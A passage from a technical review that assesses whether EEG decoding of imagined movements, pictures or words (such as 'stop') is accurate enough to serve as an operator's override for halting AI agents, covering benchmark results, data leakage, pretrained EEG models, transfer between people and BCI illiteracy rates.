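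Tangent space's lead over common spatial patterns is also less certain than it looks. On Cho2017, the 71.2% for tangent space is an average over only 16 pipelines, while the 66.7% for common spatial patterns is an average over 88. When Vasques and colleagues compared each person's best result from the two families, they found no significant difference on either large dataset.

Even the best pipeline chose the wrong hand in about one in four trials on Cho2017 and one in three on PhysionetMI. These error rates don't measure how often the decoder would miss a stop command, because it could not classify a trial as idle.

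Choosing a different pipeline for each person would seem to help a lot. The 52 people in Cho2017 had 42 different best pipelines among them, and the 109 in PhysionetMI had 93. The paper reports the average score from these best pipelines only indirectly, through ratios comparing smaller selections of pipelines with it, but those ratios imply a little over 80% on both datasets.

Much of that gain could be luck. If 1,000 decoders guessed independently on 40 trials, the luckiest would probably get at least 75% right. Real pipelines resemble one another, so the effect would be smaller, but the PhysionetMI results show signs of it. Three kinds of features averaged only about 53% there, yet they produced the best result for 40 of the 109 people. Vasques and colleagues suggest that these people need a different decoder, which may be true for some of them. Testing each person's chosen pipeline on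 a fresh recording would show how much of the gain is real.

### Why some papers report more than 80%

The most familiar test is BCI Competition IV-2a, a dataset from 2008. Nine people imagined moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue in two sessions, so chance accuracy is 25%. *Physics-informed attention temporal convolutional network for EEG-based motor imagery classification* (Altaheri, Muhammad and Alsulaiman, 2022) reported 85.4% accuracy for a neural network, ATCNet, trained and tested on data from the same person. That is well above the best two-choice result on Cho2017, even though this task has twice as many options.

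Nine people are a small sample, and they may be unusually good at motor imagery. In the Vasques benchmark, the accuracy of the best pipelines on the two large datasets had a standard deviation of 13 to 18 percentage points across people. If the standard deviation is 15 points, an average over nine people has a standard error of 5 points, compared with less than 1.5 points for 109 people.

Longer windows help too. A 10 Hz rhythm completes only 14 cycles in 1.4 seconds, so the estimate of its strength is rough. A four-second window contains 40 cycles and reduces the random error by about 40%, but the agents keep acting while the decoder collects data.

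Another problem is leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the decoder during training and inflates its accuracy. Researchers have used the same nine people's recordings for 18 years, and anyone who tries dozens of settings and keeps the ones with the best test scores is partly selecting for luck. With 288 test trials per person, chance alone moves a score of 80% by about 2.4 points in either direction, so picking each person's best of many results can add several points. *Matched-Input Estimates Differ in Sign Across Architectures* (Zhou and Roy, 2026) reports that some papers also shuffle trials from one session before splitting them into training and test sets. Neighbouring trials share slow changes in electrode contact and alertness, so training on the trials just before and after a test trial makes that trial easier to decode.

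To prevent leakage, Zhou and Roy trained decoders on one IV-2a session from each person, tested them on the other, and chose every setting from the training session alone. Their software rejected any result whose record did not confirm this. ATCNet reached 65.6%, almost 20 points below the original figure, and a simpler network called ShallowConvNet did best with 69.6%. Part of the gap may come from a less thorough search for good settings, since they varied only a few features of each network. Still, roughly 70% seems a safer estimate than 85% for distinguishing four imagined movements on a later day.

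### What pretrained EEG models have changed

Since about 2021, researchers have tried to get around the shortage of labelled trials with EEG foundation models. These neural networks first learn general patterns from large collections of recordings, mostly without labels. Developers then adapt them to a task such as motor imagery or sleep scoring, a step called fine-tuning.

*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) provides the broadest support for this approach. Its benchmark, EEG-Arena, compares 30 foundation models with 25 conventional decoders on 57 tasks, and the foundation models did better on most of them. To isolate the effect of pretraining, the researchers also trained ten of the architectures from random starting weights. With all the labelled data, all ten did better when pretrained, by an average of 8.2 percentage points, but with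 only 2% of it the average gain was 0.4 points. This is disappointing for an override, because an operator would want to record as few calibration trials as possible.

Bigger models were not consistently better. REVE-base, with 69 million parameters, beat the 408-million-parameter REVE-large on some groups of tasks. But when Chen and colleagues increased the pretraining data from 600 to 30,000 hours and kept the architecture fixed, average performance rose by 6.7 points for people whose data the decoder had already seen and by 4.2 points for new people. These averages include tasks other than motor imagery, so they don't show how much the decoding of imagined commands would improve.

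On IV-2a, Zhou and Roy found nearly the opposite ranking. All three conventional networks beat both foundation models they tested, LaBraM and CBraMod. The table shows their results next to those of Cai and colleagues, who used a different split of the same recordings.

| Decoder | Pretrained on EEG | Zhou and Roy | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowConvNet | No | 69.6% | – |
| ATCNet | No | 65.6% | – |
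| EEG Conformer | No | 61.8% | 39.5% |
| FFCL | No | – | 50.5% |
| EEGNet | No | – | 28.8% |
| CSBrain | Yes | – | 50.2% |
| CBraMod | Yes | 48.0% | 47.5% |
| LaBraM | Yes | 33.2%, without fine-tuning | 29.7% |
| TabPFN with EEG features | No | – | 47.2% |

The two papers conflict with EEG-Arena less than they seem to, because Zhou and Roy also found that pretraining helps a given network. CBraMod scored 13 to 14 points higher on IV-2a with its pretrained weights than with random ones. With only about 230 training trials per person, however, it still scored below smaller networks designed for this kind of signal. On a second dataset, with two imagined movements and three electrodes, CBraMod reached 80.9% against 84.6% for the best conventional decoder, and there was no longer a clear gap between the two groups. This test did not include the foundation models that ranked highest in EEG-Arena,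 such as REVE-base.

The frequency range of the input also affects the comparison. Motor imagery decoders often use only 8–30 Hz, while foundation models are designed for almost the full range. When Zhou and Roy gave the conventional networks the wider range, ATCNet gained 7.8 points, but EEG Conformer lost 8.8 and ShallowConvNet lost 3.7. None of these differences was statistically significant in the sample of nine people. Because they came from changing the input to conventional decoders, they are not evidence that pretraining helps some networks and harms others. But EEG-Arena gave all its conventional decoders the wider range, which may have put some of them at a disadvantage.

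The low scores from Cai and colleagues also call for some caution. EEGNet, a widely used small network, scored barely above chance on IV-2a, but it may not have had time to learn. It trained in batches of 512, so each pass through the 2,784 training trials updated it only six times, and training could stop after five passes without improvement. On the larger PhysioNet dataset, with four imagined movements, it reached 60.0%, close to the 62.6% of CSBrain, the best pretrained model.

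The most practical method in that paper is TabPFN, in the last row of the table. TabPFN is a general-purpose predictor trained on artificial tables of numbers, with no EEG data. It takes a set of labelled trials as examples and classifies new ones without changing its weights. It nearly matched fine-tuned CBraMod on IV-2a and took 1.2 minutes instead of 41.6, although the timings come from different hardware. A method this quick could let an operator recalibrate after a break, even if it made the decoder no more accurate.

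### Decoding a new person

All the scores from Vasques and colleagues and from Zhou and Roy come from decoders already trained on data from the person being tested. A new operator has a different head, a slightly different cap position and perhaps a different way of imagining the movement. *Learning aligned EEG representations with subject-specific encoders* (Lopes, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) compares covariance matrices from people doing the same task. Matrices from two sessions with one person overlap heavily, while those from two different people form separate clusters.

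One remedy is Euclidean alignment, which rescales each person's signals with the average covariance matrix of that person's own trials:

$$\tilde{X} = \bar{\Sigma}^{-1/2} X.$$

After this step, each person's average covariance matrix is close to the identity matrix, so the clouds share a centre. The method doesn't require labels for which movement the person imagined. Lopes and colleagues estimated the average from the first 24 trials so that the method could work during live use. Alignment can't help when the same brain pattern goes with different commands in different people, because it only moves and rescales the clouds.

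Lopes and colleagues also used a network with a separate first stage for each person in the training data and a classifier shared by everyone. For a new person, they had to choose one of the existing first stages and adjust it with 48 labelled trials. Collecting those trials would take just under eight minutes at the Korea University drone experiment's pace of 9.5 seconds per trial. That wait is reasonable at the start of a shift, but it rules out handing the cap to a colleague in the middle of an emergency.

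Published scores for people the decoder had not trained on vary widely. Altaheri and colleagues reported 71.0% for ATCNet on IV-2a, 14 points lower than when the network had trained on the same person. Cai and colleagues pooled trials from several volunteers, so their results may also reflect some transfer between people, but they do not claim that everyone in the test set was new.

*NeuroAtlas* (Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more pessimistic result. The study trained a simple linear classifier on the outputs of unchanged pretrained models and tested it on people who were not in the training data. Most of the EEG models at first scored significantly above chance on motor imagery. Their performance was no longer significantly above chance once the signals were limited to 4–40 Hz and the first second after the cue was removed, to exclude slow drifts and eye movements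 towards the cue.

This matters particularly for the PhysioNet scores, because the position of a target at the left, right, top or bottom of the screen indicates which movement to imagine. A decoder could do well by detecting where the volunteer looked. An operator deciding to stop the agents has no such target, so any accuracy gained this way would be lost. The Vasques benchmark is less affected because it skips the first 0.6 seconds and discards everything below 8 Hz.

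Kontras and colleagues tested only what a linear classifier can extract from an unchanged model, so fine-tuning might have recovered a real signal. Removing the first second also removes some imagery. But their filter passes brain rhythms between 8 and 30 Hz, and the imagery should continue after the first second, so a decoder that relied on signals from the motor cortex should have kept much of its accuracy.

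### Control in real time

Online experiments come closer to the conditions of an override. A recent example is *EEG-based brain-computer interface enables real-time robotic hand control* (Ding, Udompanyawit and colleagues, 2025), in which volunteers imagined moving single fingers and a robotic hand moved the finger that the decoder predicted. Fingers of the same hand are hard to tell apart with EEG because the brain areas for them lie close together and overlap.

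The decoder, a neural network, was right 80.6% of the time with two fingers and 60.6% with three, against chance levels of 50% and 33%. All 21 volunteers had used BCIs before, and the researchers first recorded training data from each person and later fine-tuned the network on that person's new data. An operator who had never used a BCI would probably do worse at first.

An error rate of one in five may be acceptable for steering a robotic hand, but it is about twice the limit for missed stops, and adding a third command raises the error rate to two in five. The volunteers also worked in trials with a set beginning and end. A few datasets in EEG-Arena include rest as an option, but a volunteer who sits still when told to rest produces much cleaner EEG than an operator who is typing, talking and clicking when not issuing a command.

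## Visual and speech imagery: how much the scalp signal carries

Picturing a red light or imagining the word "stop" is a more natural way to halt a fleet of agents than an arbitrary code such as an imagined fist clench. Pictures could also provide many more commands than motor imagery, which is limited to four or five according to *Investigating Visual Imagery as a BCI Control Strategy* (Kilmarx, Gamper and colleagues, 2022). The paper suggests that someone who wants to switch on a lamp could picture that lamp.

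Imagined pictures and words have so far been much harder to decode than imagined movements. In most careful tests, decoders identify the right picture or word only a little more often than chance, and some of that advantage may come from muscle activity or cues on the screen.

### Why pictures and words are harder to read

A decoder for imagined hand movements looks for changes in two strong rhythms at two known places, but silent speech has no comparable target. According to *Inner-Speech Decoding from EEG Across Three Corpora Under a Fixed Architecture* (Suva, Sajin and colleagues, 2026), silent speech involves overlapping networks in the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes, so the signal is spread over much of the scalp. It is also weaker than the signal from motor imagery and varies more from one attempt to the next. The task in the study's datasets is called "inner speech", but the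 volunteers silently said a given word on cue, which is closer to deliberate speech imagery than to the verbal thinking an operator does throughout the day.

Visual imagery runs roughly in the opposite direction to seeing, with frontal, parietal and higher visual areas sending signals back towards the areas that normally receive input from the eyes. *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review by Zhang, Liang and Zhou (November 2026), describes imagery as weaker and coarser than real vision. Brain activity for an imagined dog and a seen dog has a lot in common in how it represents what the object is, but much less in how it represents edges and positions.

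Imagery is also hard to average across trials because a mental picture starts at a different moment each time. When a picture appears on a screen, the brain responds after nearly the same delay in every trial, so researchers can average many trials to make the response stand out from the noise. With imagery, averaging can cancel the signal. A 10 Hz rhythm completes a cycle in 100 milliseconds, so if two attempts start 50 milliseconds apart, the peaks of one fall on the troughs of the other. Imagery decoders therefore often measure the strength of a rhythm over several seconds, which loses the precise timing that is EEG's main advantage.

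For visual imagery, the most reliable rhythm is alpha, at 8–13 Hz over the back of the head. It has the same frequency as the mu rhythm but comes from different areas. Zhang and colleagues warn that closing the eyes also strengthens alpha. An operator who shuts their eyes to picture a stop sign would change the rhythm for two reasons, and one who shuts them because of fatigue might cause a false activation.

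### Experiments with imagined pictures

Pandemic restrictions limited Kilmarx and colleagues' pilot study at Microsoft to one participant. Wearing 32 dry electrodes, the participant looked at a picture of a famous face or a scene for four seconds, then imagined it for four seconds while the screen was blank. Over three sessions, the decoder's accuracy in distinguishing faces from scenes was 59.9%, where chance was 50%.

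Accuracy did not improve with practice. It fell from 64.2% in the first session to 53.8% in the third, although the participant received no feedback during these sessions. A decoder trained on two of the sessions and tested on the remaining one still reached 59.7%, so an operator might not need to recalibrate every day. Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of pictures. For an imagined flower and hammer, it was 47.9%, no better than guessing. When the researchers repeated this test with new photographs of flowers and hammers, the decoder could not distinguish the two even while the participant was looking at them.

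In the online test, the participant imagined a face, imagined a scene or rested, then saw the decoder's answer. The decoder was right in 17 of 36 trials (47.2%), against a chance level of 33%. Kilmarx and colleagues count this as significant because it just meets their threshold, but random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time. Their imagery decoder also used frequencies up to 100 Hz, where muscles produce much of the scalp signal, so small facial movements may have helped it.

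The participant had also seen each picture just before imagining it, whereas an operator would have to produce the picture from memory. Zhang and colleagues summarise a 2024 experiment, also led by Kilmarx, that compared the two situations using four categories of picture. The decoder was right 42.1% of the time when people looked at the pictures, 30.1% when they imagined a picture they had just seen, and 26.7% when they recalled one after hearing a cue. Chance was 25% and the threshold for significance was 29.6%, so the result for recalled pictures, the condition most like an override, was not significant, and the result for pictures just seen was only barely so.

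Imagery from memory leaves some trace in the EEG. Xie, Kaiser and Cichy (2020) had people hear a word and imagine an object they had learned beforehand, and could tell pairs of objects apart from the alpha rhythm better than chance. Stecher and Kaiser (2024) got a similar result for imagined scenes that people had only read about. But Xie and colleagues averaged several trials before decoding, whereas an override should work on the first attempt. Shatek and others (2019) found no usable signal at any moment during imagery, according to a review.

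Some recent studies report much higher scores for their networks. Kwon and colleagues (2025) reached 72.3% for four imagined arm actions, where chance is 25%. Zhang and colleagues point out that Kwon's team made noisy copies of each trial before dividing the data into training and test sets. If each trial has five versions and 60% of all versions go into the training set, each test version has about a 97% chance of having a near-duplicate there. The network can then score well by recognising individual trials, without learning anything general about the actions.

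A 2026 dataset by Gao and colleagues is larger, with 22 people, ten pictures and two sessions. EEGNet's accuracy was between 62% and about 75% when choosing among three or four pictures of the same category. Here, too, each picture appeared for four seconds shortly before the imagery began, and the test trials came at random from the same session as the training trials. Lingering traces of the picture in the EEG and slow changes in the signal during the session could both have raised the accuracy.

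The most favourable result for an operator comes from a 2020 experiment that Kilmarx and colleagues cite. Its 22 participants either rested or pictured scenes for twelve words and phrases, including "stop". The decoder was right about 40% of the time, five times the chance level of 7.7%. However, Zhang and colleagues could not establish how the experimenters had separated training data from test data. Each trial also included a visual cue, and the results suggested that high frequencies carried information, which again raises the possibility of muscle activity.

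Priori, Ricci and colleagues (2026), in *A visual imagery paradigm for BCI strategies using imagined flickering patterns*, tested imagined flicker, which is simpler than imagined pictures. Imagining a flickering checkerboard seems to produce a weaker version of the brain activity that a real flicker causes. Twenty untrained volunteers first watched checkerboards flickering at 5, 7, 9 and 12 Hz. The researchers chose the two rates that worked best for each person, and the volunteers then either imagined one of those two or rested. The decoder reached 60.9% accuracy offline, against a chance level of 33%.

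This study avoided one common problem by testing the decoder on whole recordings it had not trained on. But a left arrow always cued the slower flicker, a right arrow the faster one, and a blue square rest, so the decoder might have learned which way the volunteers were directing their attention, or what was on the screen. The method also loses much of the appeal of visual imagery, since an imagined checkerboard is no more natural as a stop command than a clenched fist.

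### Imagery without a mind's eye

Some people have aphantasia, a lifelong inability to form mental images voluntarily. It lies at one end of a range of imagery vividness, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. An operator with aphantasia who was told to picture a stop sign might know what one looks like but experience no image of it.

Brain scans leave open whether a visual override could work for someone with aphantasia. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Chang and others that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen inside a scanner. When people with aphantasia tried to imagine a pattern, a decoder could identify it from activity in their primary visual cortex. But this activity differed from that of real vision. Decoding between seen and imagined patterns succeeded for the comparison group, with 43.9% accuracy,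 but not for the people with aphantasia, whose 26.2% was indistinguishable from chance.

The scans cannot show whether the same holds for EEG. If it does, an operator with aphantasia would need a decoder trained on their own attempts at imagery. Training it while they looked at pictures would be much easier but would probably fail.

The review concludes more broadly that a decoder can sometimes detect visual content in anyone's brain that the person does not experience as an image. In an override, this could cause false activations. The system might stop the fleet because the operator's visual cortex faintly represented a stop sign, even though the operator sincerely denied imagining one. It would then be hard to determine whether the decoder had made a mistake.

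### Testing the imagined word "stop"

The strictest test of speech imagery so far includes "stop", the word an operator would want to use. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (Adeika and Osuagwu, 2026) reanalysed three public datasets. In the largest, 15 people imagined saying "hello", "help me", "stop", "thank you" and "yes", 80 times each. In another, ten people silently said the Spanish words for up, down, left and right, about 56 times each. The third, KaraOne, has 14 people and only about 12 trials for each of its four words, and it also includes single speech sounds.

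Adeika and Osuagwu chose their main decoder before running any analysis. It measures the strength of the signal at each electrode in six frequency bands and combines these values with learned weights. Their software stopped if a trial appeared in both the training and test sets, or if the training data for a cross-subject test included the person being tested.

When trained and tested on the same person, the decoder identified the five phrases correctly 31.5% of the time, while chance was 20%. All 15 people scored significantly above chance. If the decoder did equally well on every phrase, it would miss about 69% of imagined "stop" commands, almost seven times the 10% limit for the lowest safety level. Accuracy was 27.9% for the Spanish words and 25.8% for the KaraOne words, with chance at 25% for both. Only two of the ten people in the Spanish dataset and one of the 14 in KaraOne beat their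 individual thresholds.

Even the 31.5% may not come from imagined speech. When the researchers decoded pairs of phrases from a single frequency band, accuracy rose from 55.8% at 8–13 Hz to 65.4% at 30–45 Hz, and was higher still at 62–100 Hz. Muscle activity also contaminates high frequencies the most, so the volunteers may have tensed their lips or jaw slightly as they imagined speaking. Differences in the number of syllables explained only a small part of the effect. Adeika and Osuagwu therefore decline to treat the result as evidence of imagined speech. If tiny movements did produce it, electrodes on the jaw would probably detect them better than electrodes on the scalp.

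Adeika and Osuagwu then tested whether a decoder trained on one person works on another. They tested every ordered pair, training on person A and testing on person B, and then the reverse, for a total of 482 tests across the three datasets. Researchers usually train on everyone except the test person, but pooling can hide a real similarity, because two people might share a pattern that the decoder misses when it also has to fit thirteen others.

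With that many tests, up to 24 would pass a 5% significance threshold by chance. Only 15 passed, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Average accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of chance in every dataset. Decoders trained on people whose own phrases were easy to decode did not work better on others. Aligning each person's data, which sometimes helps with motor imagery, made no significant difference. A contrast between imagery and rest did carry over to new people, but it was not specific to imagery.

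In another analysis, the researchers used no decoder and instead calculated how much each person's EEG differed between every pair of phrases. Two people's EEG could look quite different and still share a pattern of similarity, with "stop" closer to "yes" than to "hello" in both. But these patterns matched no better between people than they did after the researchers had shuffled the labels.

The five phrases provide the strongest evidence against transfer, because a decoder's failure on other people means little if it barely works on its own user. But if muscle activity produced most of the accuracy for those phrases, the failed transfer may only mean that people tense their faces differently. In either case, a new operator could not use a colleague's decoder.

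### Ten decoders with similar scores

Suva and colleagues kept the training procedure fixed and changed the decoder instead. They used the same Spanish dataset and two others with eight words each, one recorded from four people and the other from three. Their own network reached 39.5% on the four Spanish words, and 20.6% and 25.5% on the two eight-word datasets, where chance is 12.5%.

Suva and colleagues then compared ten decoders, from a network with 4,400 parameters to a pretrained model with 25 million. On the four words, most scored between 32% and 37%. On the first set of eight words, all scored between 17.9% and 20.6%. Scores spread more widely on the last dataset, from 16.8% to 26.8%, mainly because one small network did badly. They take the similarity of the scores as a sign that the signal in these recordings, not the decoder's design, limits accuracy.

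The researchers measured accuracy on the test trials throughout training and reported the best value, a serious problem that they partly acknowledge. Each person had about 200 trials of the four words, so each test set had about 40. A decoder that only guessed would average 25%, with a standard deviation of almost 7 points on 40 trials. The best of ten independent guessers would average about 35%, and the best of twenty about 38%. A network's scores from one round of training to the next are not independent, so 300 rounds amount to far fewer than 300 guesses, but luck could still account for much of the 39.5%.

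The researchers also decoded each recording both directly from the electrodes and from an estimate of activity in the brain's language areas. For the 39.5% and the 25.5%, they kept whichever method worked better for each person, which lets chance raise the scores further. By the same reasoning, guessing among eight words with 64 test trials should score about 19% to 20%, close to the 20.6% on the first set. This explains the 25.5% less easily, although that figure comes from only three people. Adeika and Osuagwu fixed their decoder in advance and got 26.0% to 27.9% on the same four Spanish words. The shared practice of picking the best score may also explain part of the convergence, since every decoder was tried many times on the same small test sets.

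Accuracy alone makes these experiments hard to compare because they have different numbers of commands. BCI researchers often convert it to bits of information per attempt:

$$B = \log_2 N + P \log_2 P + (1-P) \log_2 \frac{1-P}{N-1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of commands and $P$ is the accuracy. The formula assumes that all commands are equally frequent and that errors are spread evenly across the wrong commands, so the results are rough. The first row uses Zhou and Roy's best result for motor imagery.

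| Task | Chance | Accuracy | Bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four imagined movements, tested in a later session | 25% | 69.6% | 0.63 |
| Twelve pictured words or rest, cited by Kilmarx and colleagues | 7.7% | 40.1% | 0.58 |
| Two imagined flicker rates or rest, Priori and colleagues | 33% | 60.9% | 0.23 |
| Imagined face or scene, Kilmarx and colleagues | 50% | 59.9% | 0.03 |
| Five imagined phrases, Adeika and Osuagwu | 20% | 31.5% | 0.05 |
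| Four Spanish words, Suva and colleagues | 25% | 39.5% | 0.07 |
| The same four words, Adeika and Osuagwu | 25% | 27.9% | 0.003 |
| Eight words, Suva and colleagues | 12.5% | 20.6% and 25.5% | 0.04 and 0.09 |

In every speech experiment in the table, one attempt supplies less than a tenth of the single bit that "stop everything" requires.

### Where accuracies of 80 to 99% come from

Many published accuracies for imagined speech from EEG are far higher. In a 2020 competition that used the five phrases, the winning entry reached 82.6%. The KaraOne paper reported up to 90% for distinguishing consonants from vowels. On one of the eight-word datasets, other researchers have reported 96% to 99% for choosing among four of the words.

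Leakage probably explains many such figures. The problem with shuffled trials in motor imagery gets worse when researchers cut each recording into short segments and put segments from the same recording in both the training and test sets. The decoder can then identify which recording a test segment came from and infer the word from that.

Other researchers process the data before splitting it into training and test trials. Common spatial patterns uses the labels to choose its filters, and with many electrodes and few trials, it can always find filters that separate the commands, even in pure noise. If researchers calculate the filters from all the trials, the test labels influence the features, and a classifier can score above chance on the test trials even when the EEG carries no information about the commands.

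Slow drift in the signal can inflate a decoder's accuracy when an experiment groups its trials by command. If a volunteer imagines "stop" for five minutes and then "yes" for five minutes, the electrode gel is a little drier and the volunteer a little sleepier in the second half, so a decoder can separate the two words without detecting either. Zhang and colleagues recount the best-known case, in which people looked at pictures rather than imagining them. An early dataset used 40 kinds of picture and showed each kind in its own block. A reanalysis found that accuracy fell to chance when pictures of different kinds followed one another in rapid succession.

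Even with a perfect split, a decoder can also succeed by picking up on the cues instead of the imagined speech. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies of internal speech have to separate imagined content from the cues used to prompt it. In KaraOne, some prompts are whole words and others are single sounds, and Adeika and Osuagwu could tell the two types apart with 83.7% accuracy. Their decoder for the vowel "ee" reached 58.8%, but every prompt with "ee" was a single sound, while more than half of the others were words. When they removed the words, accuracy dropped to 51.2%, no better than chance.

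None of this proves that every high figure is wrong. Suva and colleagues flag several results as probable leakage, largely because they are far above everything else on the same data. In one case, a network scored 82.4% where EEGNet reached about 36%. That is good reason for suspicion, but they did not rerun the experiments. They set aside the 82.6% from the competition because it comes from a special test set. Adeika and Osuagwu say they cannot fully account for the gap between the older results and their own.

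But independent checks support the low numbers. Adeika and Osuagwu cite a 2026 comparison by Van Dyck, which tested seven decoders on nine datasets under one strict procedure. Accuracy within a category of imagined speech was mostly at chance, and the best result for a pair of words was 62.7%. A group led by Khanday got 25.7% to 30.2% accuracy on the five phrases when it trained and tested on the same person, and chance-level accuracy on new people. Two of its five models had been pretrained on large EEG collections.

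### Would more data raise the ceiling?

The low scores may mean that the scalp signal contains too little information about the imagined word, in which case no decoder will ever do much better. Or the information may be there, but the decoders were trained on too few examples to extract it, in which case more data could help.

A simple model shows the difference. Suppose that the best possible combination of EEG features separates two commands by $d$ standard deviations. If the values for each command follow a bell curve, a perfectly trained decoder is right with probability

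$$\Phi(d/2),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 60%, about that of the Microsoft pilot, corresponds to $d \approx 0.5$, and 90% corresponds to $d \approx 2.6$. If $d$ really is 0.5, more training data cannot help a perfectly trained decoder, because every new attempt is as noisy as the last. The only way to reach 90% would be to combine about 26 attempts, which would take the operator nearly two minutes at four seconds each.

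Real decoders have to estimate the best combination from examples. With $n$ training trials and $k$ independent features, accuracy falls to roughly

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d^2}{2\sqrt{d^2 + 4k/n}}\right).$$

A signal that could support 90% accuracy still gives about 84% when there are as many features as trials, but only about 68% when there are eleven features for every trial. The datasets that Adeika and Osuagwu used had between 1.4 and 11 features per training trial, so a useful signal could in principle go undetected in the smaller ones.

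They tested this possibility by cutting the number of features, for instance by keeping only one frequency band or only the electrodes near the speech areas. This should have helped if the decoder had been struggling with too many features. Seven of the 20 tests changed accuracy significantly, and all seven lowered it. They also tried 23 versions of the covariance methods that work well for motor imagery, which use how pairs of electrodes vary together, but none brought a significant improvement. Neither did shorter time windows or two standard neural networks. This is better evidence for a limit in the signal than the convergence of the ten decoders, because the main decoder's scores did not depend on picking the best test result. They did pick the best short time window that way, but this could only have raised its score, and it still did not help. These tests do not settle the question,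 though, because simplifying the data can also discard the signal.

The searches could also have missed some signals. In a companion study, Adeika and Osuagwu added artificial effects of known size to real recordings to test what their decoders could detect. In the Spanish dataset, the main decoder could detect a drop of about half a microvolt in the mu and beta rhythms. It could not tell apart words that differed only in the timing of a rhythm, however large the effect was. Imagined speech might leave a trace of that kind, or one too faint for the decoder to detect.

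In the same paper, the datasets with more trials per phrase gave better results. The one with 80 trials was 11.5 points above chance, the one with 56 was 2.9 points above, and the one with 12 was 0.8 points above. Adeika and Osuagwu found no other variable that put the three in this order, and they recommend larger datasets over further work on decoders. The pretraining results from EEG-Arena also support collecting more data, since models trained on more hours of recordings performed better across many EEG tasks.

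The ordering is weak evidence by itself. Three datasets would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, and these also differ in language, vocabulary and equipment. The dataset at the top is also the one that failed the check for muscle activity, so more trials may have helped the decoder learn facial movements. For the Spanish words, Adeika and Osuagwu added trials in which the same people spoke the words aloud or visualised them, which gave the decoder up to 2.5 times as many examples but did not improve accuracy.

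The two sides are closer than they first appear, because Suva and colleagues argue for a ceiling only on the existing public recordings and also recommend more participants and better recording methods. A direct test would record the same few people for thousands of trials, with the words in random order and sensors on the lips and jaw, and measure how accuracy changes as the decoder trains on more trials. If accuracy levelled off near 30% for five phrases, the signal would be the limit. If it kept rising when the decoder used only frequencies below those that muscles dominate, the case for collecting more data would be much stronger. Even then, each operator would have to record the extra trials unless transfer between people also improved. At 9.5 seconds per trial, the pace of the Korea University drone experiment, a thousand trials would take more than two and a half hours.

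## BCI illiteracy and differences between people

An override has to work for whoever is on duty, so it matters how many people fall far below the average accuracy and whether those who do well can repeat their results on another day. BCI researchers call failure to reach a set accuracy "BCI illiteracy", though some of them dislike the name.

### How the threshold sets the rate

A user counts as BCI-illiterate if their accuracy with a particular BCI stays below a chosen threshold. For two imagined movements the threshold is often 70%, the figure in *A Comprehensive Review on Critical Issues and Possible Solutions of Motor Imagery*. If $a_i$ is the accuracy of user $i$ and $N$ people take part, the illiteracy rate at threshold $\theta$ is

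$$R(\theta) = \frac{\text{number of users with } a_i < \theta}{N}.$$

The definition leaves out the cause of the low accuracy, as *Proficiency in motor imagery is linked to the lateralization of focused ERD* (Angulo-Sherman, León-Domínguez and colleagues, 2025) points out. The rate it gives also depends heavily on $\theta$. *A Neurophysiological Stratification Framework for Intermediate Motor Imagery-BCI Users* (Duan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites published rates of 6.7%, 15–30% and over 50%, and attributes part of the spread to inconsistent thresholds.

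The lowest figure comes from *How many people are able to operate an EEG-based brain-computer interface (BCI)?* (Guger, Edlinger and colleagues, 2003), which tested 99 people for 20 to 30 minutes each at an exposition in Graz, Austria. The volunteers imagined moving their right hand or feet in 40 trials. The researchers fitted a decoder to each person's data, and the volunteers then used it to move a bar on a screen in 40 more trials. About 93% scored above 60%. Duan and colleagues add that only 20% scored above 80%.

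A later paper from the same group, *How many people are able to control a P300-based brain–computer interface (BCI)?* (Guger, Daban and colleagues, 2009), gives the full distribution, although it describes the movements as left and right hand. The table compares that distribution with OpenBMI, a dataset of 54 people from *EEG dataset and OpenBMI toolbox for three BCI paradigms* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2019).

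| Threshold | Below it in Graz | Below it in OpenBMI, first day |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.7% | 35.2% |
| 70% | 48.7% | 55.6% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 93.8% | 81.5% |

Raising the threshold from 60% to 70% relabels 42% of the people tested in Graz as BCI illiterate, even though their performance is the same. People can also pass the 60% threshold by luck, since a decoder that guessed at random would reach it over 40 trials about 13% of the time.

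An override that may miss at most one stop in ten needs something closer to the last row. The comparison is loose because these decoders never had to recognise the idle state. *Consumer-grade EEG devices* came closer to that task by testing self-paced motor imagery in 23 untrained users. About 20% of them lacked a strong enough mu rhythm response, and another 30% were slow.

### The same people with three kinds of signal

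OpenBMI is the standard comparison because the same people tried three kinds of BCI on two days. In the motor imagery task, they imagined grasping with the left or right hand. In the second task, they picked one of 36 symbols using a speller that detects event-related potentials, the brain's responses to events such as a flash. In the third, they looked at one of four flickering targets.

| Signal | Chance | Threshold | Failed on day one | Failed on day two |
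|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery | 50% | 70% | 55.6% | 51.9% |
| Event-related potentials | 3% | 90% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Flickering-light responses | 25% | 90% | 13.0% | 7.4% |

Motor imagery had the most lenient threshold but by far the most failures. Imagery scores were almost uncorrelated with scores for either of the other signals, so someone who cannot control a BCI by imagining movements may do well with a flashing display.

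Lee, Kwon and colleagues conclude that nobody failed with all three signals, but this holds only if a pass on either day counts. One person missed every threshold on the first day, scoring 63.1% for motor imagery, 86.1% for event-related potentials and 53.0% for flicker. On the second day this person passed with motor imagery alone, at 78.0%. Had this person been working a shift on the first day, none of the three signals would have met its threshold.

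### The user, the decoder or the training

The word "illiteracy" suggests that the user lacks an ability, and there are physical reasons why that might be true. *High Theta and Low Alpha Powers May Be Indicative of BCI-Illiteracy* mentions that EEG can miss activity inside the folds of the cortex, and that low performers' recordings tend to be noisier. *Predicting Mental Imagery-Based BCI Performance from Personality, Cognitive Profile and Neurophysiological Patterns* (Jeunet, N'Kaoua and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of 80 people in which the strength of a resting rhythm over the motor areas, measured for two minutes, correlated with accuracy (r = 0.53). That accounts for 28% of the variation in accuracy between people, which is substantial but leaves most of it unexplained.

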